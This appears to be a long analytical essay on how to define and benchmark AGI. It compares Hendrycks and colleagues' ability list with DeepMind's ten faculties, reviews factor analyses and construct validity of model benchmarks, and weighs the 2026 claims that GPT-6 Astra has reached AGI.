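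GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is the most striking result, because the model knows so much. It learned those facts in training, and talking to a user does not change the trained model. The tasks in this category require a system to remember the ending of a novel draft it saw yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week.

Developers often work around this by putting old conversations or whole document collections into the model's context window, the text it can consider at once. They may also let it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. They argue that long contexts are expensive and will not scale to tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the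 model's weights as the model gains experience.

They are probably right about cost, but their tasks do not require any particular kind of memory. A user who asks for yesterday's grocery list does not care whether the system changed its weights or looked in a file. A system that keeps good notes could pass several of these tasks, so its score would depend partly on whether the grader counted the notes as memory.

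A high total can hide a zero like this one. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage. They recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to a simple average for the same reason and proposes another way to combine the scores.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the published total does not cover the much stronger models that followed. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original paper's scores to represent a frontier model.

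*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its categories in advance, which prevents a system from passing by doing well in a few favourable subjects. It also finds two gaps. The definition does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions, and it does not say whether a system may pass if someone has to prompt it through each task. Hendrycks and colleagues do tell graders to reword questions or use similar but distinct ones, which guards against memorised answers. The first gap remains, however, because a system that can answer a reworded travel-planning question may still fail at a new kind of problem.

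DeepMind's researchers instead objected that existing efforts, including this one, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. A total score of 100% means mastery of everything tested, which is more than a college degree requires. GPT-5's 57% therefore does not mean that it has 57% of a typical graduate's ability, and many graduates would presumably score below 100% too.

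### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divided cognition into ten faculties. Shane Legg, who had tried to capture general intelligence in one formula in 2007, was among the authors. Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception, which includes understanding text and speech as well as images
- generation, or producing text, speech and actions
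- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, which means they combine several basic faculties. Each of the ten contains more specific abilities. Memory, for instance, includes remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop and forgetting outdated information.

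Burnell and colleagues propose measuring a system against these faculties in three stages. First, evaluators give it a wide range of tasks that test each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning developers can't see or train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, because a system may do well or badly on one format for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

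Evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma. Burnell and colleagues chose this minimum because much real work depends on knowledge and skills that people develop through schooling.

The last stage produces a profile showing the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that outperforms 620 of 1,000 people at reasoning is at the 62nd percentile for that faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real tasks.

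They say that a system scoring above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people it matches differ from one faculty to the next. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 would be below the median on all ten, and about 1 in 11 would be above it on all ten. Most people would therefore score higher than a system at the median on some faculties and lower on others.

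Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems but did not score any real ones. They did not think existing benchmarks were good enough, since many are public and few cover metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. They warn that even with better tests, a system's answers can vary widely from one attempt to the next, and a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to measure. They have theoretical reasons to think that each faculty matters in practice, but say that researchers still need to show how weaknesses in these faculties affect real work. A company would still have to test a system on the job it wants done.

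DeepMind's researchers prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and they judge memory by what the system can keep track of, whatever the mechanism. A chatbot that stores notes could therefore get a good memory score from DeepMind, while Hendrycks and colleagues might see the notes as a contortion that hides weak memory.

DeepMind's approach has its own difficulty, because the same model counts as more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large that effect can be. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test. A history quiz, for example, no longer measures a system's memory if the system may search the internet. Burnell and colleagues let the designers of each test decide which tools to allow, but insist that people in the human sample get the same ones.

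### The Kaggle competition

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a post that accompanied the paper, announced a $200,000 competition to design some of the missing tests. The competition ran on Kaggle from 17 March to 16 April 2026 and covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These are only five of the ten faculties, so even excellent tests could not have provided a complete profile of any system.

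Turn Bench, which one of its two creators describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, won a prize for executive functions. In some of its games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so a good player may have to abandon the farm. In one game, Claude Haiku wrote that building the farm had been a critical mistake, then decided it must finish what it had started and kept building.

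This is a clear failure to change plans, and the games are simple enough that difficult rules are unlikely to explain it. However, the human comparison included only five people, far fewer than DeepMind's protocol requires. The creator also doubted that success in these games would carry over to useful work. Psychologists have spent decades checking how human test scores relate to job performance, but he noted that little comparable evidence exists for language models.

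In another entrant's benchmark, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), models had to schedule employees' shifts. The schedules can be scored objectively because a standard optimisation program can find the best possible one. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 100 out of 100 on small schedules but 53.8 on the largest, which had up to 3,360 slots. The test shows roughly where each model's planning breaks down. It also illustrates the problem with tools, because a model that could run the optimisation program would do well without planning the schedule itself.

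One of DeepMind's four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition test from the company Eros Innovation. According to the company's press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), GAUGE checks whether a model that recognises its own uncertainty also declines to answer. Asking a model about its confidence would not test this, because a model can report low confidence and still answer.

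The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reported that commenters on the forum Hacker News thought an AI had written the entry that won another grand prize. The article does not name or examine the entry, so it is weak evidence of the entry's quality.

Google has since turned to reliability, which is not one of the ten faculties. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced a reliability test with 544 prompts and another Kaggle competition.

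### The place of language and games

DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for language. It places understanding language under perception, producing it under generation, learning a new language under learning, and linguistic knowledge, including the number of languages a system knows, under memory. A system that writes excellent English could therefore still have a weak overall language profile if it could not learn a new language from a textbook.

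Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing their own category, worth 10% of the AGI score, but they also test language elsewhere. Under auditory processing, speech recognition, the quality of a system's voice and the ability to hear the separate sounds in words make up another 8% of the score. Reading and writing speed add 2%, so about a fifth of the score directly tests language. Many of the remaining questions also require a system to understand instructions in English.

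Neither list has a category for games. In both, a game is a task that draws on several abilities, so the closest category for a particular kind of play depends on which abilities the game requires.

| Activity | Closest place in the Hendrycks list | Closest place in DeepMind's list |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a written story | Reading and writing | Perception |
| Writing a letter | Reading and writing | Generation |
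| Planning several moves ahead | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Working out the rules of a new game | On-the-spot reasoning | Problem solving and learning |
| Guessing what an opponent believes | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition |
| Reacting quickly in an arcade game | Speed | None, but measured across all faculties |

Strategic play fits best under planning, which DeepMind's paper describes as building and pruning something like a decision tree. Deep Blue did almost exactly this in chess. But planning is only one of six abilities listed under executive functions, and the protocol requires varied tasks, so a program that could plan only chess moves would fail most of them. It would do no better on the Hendrycks list, where planning is worth 1% and the sample planning question is about flights.

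Hendrycks and colleagues also place the abstract reasoning that ARC-AGI measures under on-the-spot reasoning, so even a perfect ARC-AGI result could contribute only part of that category's 10%. Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, would presumably give abstract reasoning far more weight.

Conversation involves abilities from even more categories. DeepMind lists persuasion, negotiation and deception as social skills, and the Turing test requires deception as well as knowledge and reasoning.

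### Movement, speed and creativity

Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors and moving parts. They include a question about the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, so a system has to understand some movements but doesn't have to make them. DeepMind counts control of a body or robot as part of generation. It gives few details about touch and smell. These senses might help a cooking robot, but their importance for intelligence is unclear.

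*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but reaches a very different result, because it bases half of its generality score on sensory and motor ability. A system that scored zero in that category could score at most 50% overall.

Speed is one of the ten abilities on the Hendrycks list, where it covers tasks from reading to drawing circles with a mouse. Burnell and colleagues did not make it a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to record it for every faculty. Their approach is better for machines because faster chips could raise a system's AGI score without changing what it knows or how it reasons. Rewarding faster hardware seems inconsistent with Hendrycks and colleagues' decision to ignore the quality of a system's moving parts.

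Neither list has a separate category for creativity. Burnell and colleagues explain that creativity is often defined as producing work that is both new and good, but judgments of quality are subjective and differ between fields. They instead test related abilities, such as switching between ways of thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues give some credit for producing many ideas quickly, as part of memory retrieval. Their question about uses for a pencil resembles a common psychological test of creativity, although a long list of uses may not include a good one.

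The Hendrycks list has no category for metacognition. The closest item is avoiding hallucinations, which makes up 4% of the score. The list also leaves out specialised job skills, because it is meant to measure the abilities of an educated person, not the combined expertise of a whole economy. Hendrycks and his coauthors warn that the score does not directly predict how much work a system could automate.

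Burnell and colleagues leave out a system's propensities, what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Two systems with identical profiles could differ greatly in their tendency to take risks, and a company would need to know that before deploying either one.

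## Whether categories of intelligence can justify a choice of benchmarks

Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as one of ten basic abilities and DeepMind's researchers don't, so an evaluator has to decide which list to trust, if either. Both lists support the same kind of argument for choosing some benchmarks over others:

1. Intelligence consists of certain categories of ability.
2. Each benchmark measures one of those categories.
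3. A general intelligence needs all of them.
4. Evaluators should therefore choose benchmarks that cover every category.

Neither group states the argument this plainly, but an evaluator relies on something close to it when adding a memory test to a set of maths exams because memory is on the list. If the argument works, it also gives outsiders a reason to object when a developer reports only the benchmarks on which its model does well.

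### Human categories and machine scores

The categories in CHC theory come from how people's test scores vary together, and machines' scores may not vary in the same way. Several researchers have checked this by repeating the analysis on language models' scores.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ryan Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's list. They found three factors, or groups of scores that tend to rise and fall together, and labelled them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). The three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in the models' scores.

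The three factors look a little like a list of human abilities, but some of the groupings were unexpected. A test of recognising toxic comments was grouped with mathematical reasoning, while two tests of deduction had only weak links to the reasoning factor. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse, so the split between those two factors may partly reflect training choices. The sample was also small, and many of the models were closely related, since OpenAI and Cohere had made 17 of the 29. The three factors scored 0.70 on a standard index of how well such an analysis fits the data, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

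Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 Hugging Face models and kept 591, most of them small. They sorted 12 tests in advance into four CHC categories: on-the-spot reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing. The scores did not fit these categories, and the statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A different statistical model fitted better. It had one general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a weaker factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading.

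The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, none of which covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But people's scores on the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range of tests probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* in 2025. It describes a principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that ranked high on it were good at operating computers but poor at interpreting video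 and at advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. CHC theory has no category that corresponds to this second component.

A more recent study suggests that the pattern may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component captured 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He reads this as a sign of growing specialisation but says the sample is too small to confirm it. The 64% is hard to interpret because, with four models, the largest component must capture at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common.

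| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor (66%) and a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | One component (about half) and a doubtful second |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component (90%) |

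The percentages are not comparable, because each depends on which models and tests the researchers included. But all four studies found that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. They differ on which categories of ability underlie this general tendency, and none of them found the same categories that are used to describe human intelligence.

The tendency of models' scores to correlate across benchmarks does not prove that models have a single general ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores can correlate without one. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills and every test draws equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the correlation between people's scores on different tests. According to Krakauer, models' scores might also correlate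 because developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text, design each one to improve on the last, and know which benchmarks people will use to judge them. Epoch AI adds that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations in samples that cover a long period.

The choice of benchmarks depends on which explanation is right. In the 2025 analysis, Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately but customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. A few good benchmarks would be enough in the deep world, because any others would lead to the same conclusion, but in the contingent world an ability that nobody tests may lag far behind the rest.

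There is some evidence for each. Claude's relative weakness at advanced mathematics suggests that Anthropic's work on programming did not fully carry over, and developers spend heavily on specialised training data, which would make less sense in a deep world. But Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably did not train them on. Models also do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a test of writing large programs from scratch. While the question is open, testing more categories is safer.

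Factor studies also find only abilities on which the test-takers differ, and more data of the same kind would not fix this. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories on the Hendrycks list, so a sample of such models would never reveal memory storage as a category. Human factor studies likewise miss anything that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a chair from an unfamiliar angle. Such an ability may be essential to intelligence and very hard for machines, as Moravec observed about perception and movement.

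A defender of the two lists can reply that the categories don't have to describe how machines work. A driving examiner tests both parking and motorway driving because drivers need both, whether or not they rely on separate parts of the brain. This is a good reply, especially for AGI, because its definition refers to what people can do. But it replaces the claim that intelligence consists of these categories with a claim about which abilities people have and want machines to have. The statistics behind CHC theory support that claim much less, because they show how people differ from each other rather than what they need.

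### Whether a benchmark measures one ability

In the HellaSwag benchmark, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, such as what a woman trying to wash a dog will do next. Ilić and Gignac classed it as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues classed it as a test of specialist knowledge, but in the latter's results it grouped with comprehension.

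The scores of the 591 models don't support classifying HellaSwag as a reasoning test. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests that Ilić and Gignac had put under reasoning, both math tests, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had put under reading. An evaluator who included HellaSwag to cover reasoning would mostly have measured the same thing as a reading test.

Epoch AI found a related pattern across many benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. This is weaker evidence of a labelling problem, because even perfect tests of two abilities would correlate if the abilities improved together. But knowing a benchmark's category helps fairly little in predicting which others it will resemble.

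A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for, and philosophers disagree about how to establish this. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's account, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict for language models. Researchers have traced narrow behaviours such as addition to mechanisms inside models, but have found no comparable mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning.

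Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, asked instead whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Their approach avoids the question of what exists inside a model. Freiesleben objects that it gives researchers little help with the part they find hardest, which is defining reasoning.

He prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They proposed that an ability gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of tested relations between the ability, other abilities and the tasks used to measure them. For reasoning, the work would go roughly like this:

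- **Draw the network.** Researchers say which narrow tasks make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. They also say how reasoning should relate to other abilities. Freiesleben's example, taken from research on people, is that it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
- **Build a test for each task.** Two independent tests of sequence continuation should give similar results, and the questions should not have appeared in the models' training data.
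- **Combine the tests and check the correlations.** The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Researchers calculate it for many models and see whether it correlates with the other abilities as the network says it should.
- **Deal with any conflict.** If the correlations are wrong, either the tests are bad or the network is.

This is better than naming a benchmark "reasoning" and publishing a ranking. It would have revealed the problem with HellaSwag, since scores on a reasoning test should agree more closely with scores on other reasoning tests than with scores on a reading test.

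When benchmark scores don't relate to each other as expected, Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmarks first, because researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully. This is sensible when one benchmark disagrees with ten others, but it works less well when the expected relations come from studies of people. Almost all benchmark scores correlate positively across language models, so a rule that reasoning must be unrelated to emotional intelligence would probably reject every available pair of tests, including good ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only models released at about the same time, or by checking what correlation remains after removing the general factor. Freiesleben accepts that the network of relations for language models may differ from the human one.

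### Combining scores and choosing weights

A person can lack one of the categories and still have general intelligence. A blind person would score zero for visual processing on the Hendrycks list and lose 10% of the total, but nobody would conclude that the person's intelligence was not general. The claim that general intelligence needs every category is more plausible for AGI, because a machine that could not see would be unable to do many tasks that people as a group can do. But the claim then follows from defining AGI by what people as a group can do, and anyone who prefers another definition can reject it.

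People who accept the claim still have to decide how strictly to apply it. Suppose two systems take tests in three categories. One scores 95, 90 and 5, and the other scores 60 in each.

| Way of combining the scores | 95, 90 and 5 | 60, 60 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 35 | 60 |
| Minimum | 5 | 60 |

The uneven system scores higher on the average but much lower on the other two measures. Averaging is inconsistent with the claim that all categories are necessary, because strength in one category can make up for weakness in another. Using the minimum applies that claim literally, since a system's score is that of its worst category.

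But the minimum and the geometric mean are poor measures of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, so both would get a total of zero on either measure, despite the large improvement between them. An average is more useful for tracking progress. The minimum is the better check on a claim that AGI has arrived, because that claim implies that nothing important is missing.

The average also depends on how the categories are weighted. In the example, each counts for a third. If the last category, where the uneven system is weak, counted for 40% and the others for 30% each, that system's average would drop to 57.5 and it would no longer rank first. The ranking changes once the weak category's weight passes about 37%, and it is hard to imagine evidence precise enough to show that memory, for example, should count for 33% rather than 38%.

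Giving every category equal weight leaves this choice to whoever divides up the list. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated long-term memory as one category out of nine instead of two out of ten, the same answers from GPT-5 would have scored about 61% rather than 57%.

The scores also need a common scale. A 60 on an easy vocabulary quiz and a 60 on a hard maths exam don't represent the same level of ability, and an evaluator could raise the uneven system's 5 to 50 just by finding an easier test. DeepMind's proposal to report the percentage of people a system outperforms makes results easier to compare than raw scores, provided the human sample is good.

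### Intelligence itself as a category

One can also ask what sort of category intelligence itself belongs to. The answer affects whether a list of abilities is the right basis for choosing tests.

Intelligence might be a natural kind, like gold. All gold has the atomic number 79, and that one fact explains its colour, density and resistance to rust. A chemist can therefore identify gold with one good test of its composition, without surveying its typical features. If intelligence is similar, evaluators should look for the best test of the underlying property. Legg and Hutter take this approach with their formula, as does Chollet with his definition, each trying to state what intelligence is in one expression.

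Intelligence might be a cluster of abilities, such as learning, planning and conversation, in which a system needs most but no particular one is essential. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no single feature is common to all games. Some have winners, some need skill and some need more than one player, and they share overlapping features as members of a family do. If intelligence is similar, testing many abilities would make sense, but there would be no exact list of them and no natural pass mark, and the claim that general intelligence needs every category would be false.

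A third possibility is that "intelligence" is a label people apply to abilities they recognise and value in themselves. A list of human abilities would then be an obvious place to start, but it would reflect human interests and give no reason to expect the abilities of other minds to fall into the same categories.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that AI researchers lean toward realist or pluralist views of intelligence, often without saying so. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular environment, and that it makes no sense to rank them. Most researchers fall somewhere between the two.

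The paper classifies ARC-AGI as a realist benchmark because it sums up intelligence in one score. Pluralists prefer separate tests for separate abilities, such as FANToM, which tests only reasoning about what other people believe. When larger models improve at many tasks together, realists see progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at the tasks they chose to measure.

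One of the paper's examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This works very well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist can answer that ants and people both solve the problem of planning a route, but in different ways. A pluralist replies that "planning a route" is a human description of what the ant does, and that the ant has no such problem.

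Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a drawback. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

The pluralists' case is strong for ants and octopuses but much weaker for AI systems, because developers build these to do human work, so they face the same problems people do. A client can compare a contract drafted by a model with one drafted by a lawyer without deciding whether the model and the lawyer have the same kind of mind. However, this comparison supports a claim about drafting contracts, and a pluralist would be right to ask for more evidence before anyone extends that claim to intelligence.

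### Circular tests

If someone defines intelligence as a list of abilities and tests a system on them, they learn only how well it did on that list. The further conclusion that the system is generally intelligent comes from the definition. Someone with a different definition can run different tests and reach the opposite conclusion, and neither result gives the other person a reason to change their mind. For example, Chollet and Hendrycks would reach very different judgments of a model that is excellent at ARC-AGI puzzles and mediocre elsewhere.

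Nomological networks can be circular in a less obvious way. Freiesleben writes that revising the network amounts to revising the meaning of the ability. Suppose researchers start with the human network and drop every reasoning benchmark whose scores don't correlate with working memory. The remaining benchmarks will show the human pattern, and someone could then cite them as evidence that machine abilities are organised like human ones, even though the researchers produced the pattern by choosing which benchmarks to keep.

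A definition avoids this problem when scores on its tests predict something outside those tests. Human intelligence tests have some support of this kind, because the general factor helps predict people's education, job performance and health. Freiesleben wants similar evidence for machines. If a company picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, someone should check whether models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better.

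Neither ability list has much of this support yet, as both groups acknowledge. Until someone links the scores to real work, the lists are reasonable proposals about what to test, well grounded in research on people.

### Other grounds for choosing tests

In 2021 Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised treating benchmarks such as GLUE and the image-recognition test ImageNet as measures of general ability. They compared this practice to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms have labels such as "things that are tall" and "things you see in the sky", and a door marked "everything else" leads outdoors.

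"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that no benchmark can stand for ability in general, because any finite set of tasks reflects somebody's choices about what to include. It calls on researchers to say what a benchmark covers and limit their claims to that. The criticism also applies to lists of categories, since a list of ten abilities is a finite selection too. It does not show that all lists are equally bad, because ten well-chosen abilities cover more than a set of maths exams does.

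In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed starting from individual questions. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects, and had a language model rate more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks on these scales. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This method does not assume that each benchmark measures one thing. The ratings showed, for example, that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logic also demanded a lot of specialised knowledge.

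An evaluator can use the scales to find gaps, such as a reasoning test with no easy questions, and choose tests to fill them. Zhou's team also used the ratings to predict whether a model would succeed on questions it had not attempted, with good results, so the scales have some of the outside support that the ability lists lack. But the team still had to choose the 18 scales, and it drew heavily on human psychology to do so. If machines struggle with something not on the scales, the ratings will miss it.

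Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue instead that evaluators should measure how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, without assuming a fixed list of important tasks or a hidden property called intelligence. They imagine engineers building a robot to play sports. One engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails when asked to play polo.

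They also point out that an average score hides important differences. Two systems with the same average may fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other on some trivial ones. Users would have much more trouble knowing when to trust the second system.

Their own measure of breadth doesn't quite work as written. It places tasks on a scale of difficulty, calculates how widely a system's successes are spread along it, and defines generality as one divided by that spread. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 4 therefore gets only an eighth of the generality score of a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, even though the first system can do everything the second can and much more.

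A deeper problem is that breadth is always relative to a set of tasks. Dhar and colleagues show that averaging over many independent tasks makes an estimate more accurate, so that 16 tasks give about a quarter of the error of one. This assumes that evaluators draw the tasks at random from the whole environment they care about. Nobody has a catalogue of all cognitive tasks, so choosing benchmarks still means choosing an environment. Legg and Hutter had a similar problem in choosing a reference machine.

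Something like a catalogue exists for paid work. The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelancing platforms, and human graders compare what an AI system delivers with what a professional delivered. An evaluator who samples projects this way can say what population the sample represents, and a good result is useful whatever intelligence turns out to be. Sampling work also tests combinations of abilities, which separate tests of memory and reasoning may miss.

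Freelancing platforms list many design and programming jobs but very few in nursing or management, and no labour market includes comforting a friend. If a system completes most freelance projects because its developer trained it on thousands of similar ones, its success is weak evidence of general intelligence. When a system fails a project, evaluators may not know whether the cause was poor planning, poor visual perception or a lost file, and a list of abilities would help them find out.

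In its 2026 article, Epoch AI suggests choosing benchmarks by the question they should help answer. Its nine questions include whether AI can do a whole job instead of parts of one, and whether AI can learn on the fly. To test the second, Epoch built EBR-bench, in which a model plays the same long board game repeatedly. Models started out decent at the game but had so far shown little sign of improving with repetition. The result helps anyone deciding whether tests before release can reveal what a system will be able to do after months of use, and Epoch did not need a theory of intelligence to justify the test.

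Evaluators who choose benchmarks to fit a particular question can't expect one set to suit every purpose, but they can still use categories of intelligence to help choose. If the question is whether a system can do everything people can, evaluators need to look for its failures, and one serious failure is enough to answer no. A list of human abilities is a good guide to where to look, even if the boundaries between its categories are somewhat arbitrary. If the system passes the tests for every ability on the list, evaluators still have to look for failures outside it.

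## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

At the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI did not claim AGI in its launch materials.

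Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that his post credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra and mentioned another 400,000 Nvidia chips on the way. Huang had announced AGI before, and TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had recently called the term effectively meaningless. Huang has a financial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells chips, but that doesn't make him wrong.

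A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone checking the claim therefore has to choose one first, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

### Astra against the proposed tests

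The society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing. It separated direct tests of Astra from results for earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society concluded the evidence did not yet show AGI.

The table compares some of the tests on the society's list, along with OpenAI's own definition of AGI, with the public evidence.

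| Criterion | What a system must do | Public evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Pass for a person in written conversation | Results for earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers cannot account for | Results for earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten varied tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |
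| Coffee Test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Untested, and Astra has no body |
| Employment Test | Do the jobs people are paid to do | Partial: 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of office tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Work autonomously and outperform people at most economically valuable work | Partial: 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks |

Earlier models' results in the imitation game are reasonable but not conclusive evidence of how a newer model would do. GPT-4.5 passed with a persona and failed without one, so a newer model with a different manner could do worse even if it were more intelligent.

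The society was stricter about mathematics. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, which OpenAI said it had formalized and verified using Astra. The society noted that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to Astra. The same caution applies to the society's own use of earlier GPT results.

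The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a list of ten tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might manage one or two. There is at least some published evidence that Astra can do two of the tasks, which are learning the basics of a new video game quickly and converting written proofs into a form a computer can check. But the list also includes writing Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so failing the test does not show that a system lacks ordinary human generality.

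OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a "highly autonomous" system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared this definition with Astra's results. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is clear progress, but Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench is hard to reconcile with a claim that it already does most work better than people.

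The consultancy Forrester disagreed with the AGI Society and concluded that AGI has arrived. Its paper *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes four stages of AGI and puts Astra in the lowest. A system at that stage works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision" and can identify gaps in its knowledge but not reliably fill them. Most people would call a system limited to one domain narrow, so the two verdicts are compatible.

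### Large gains and a flat average

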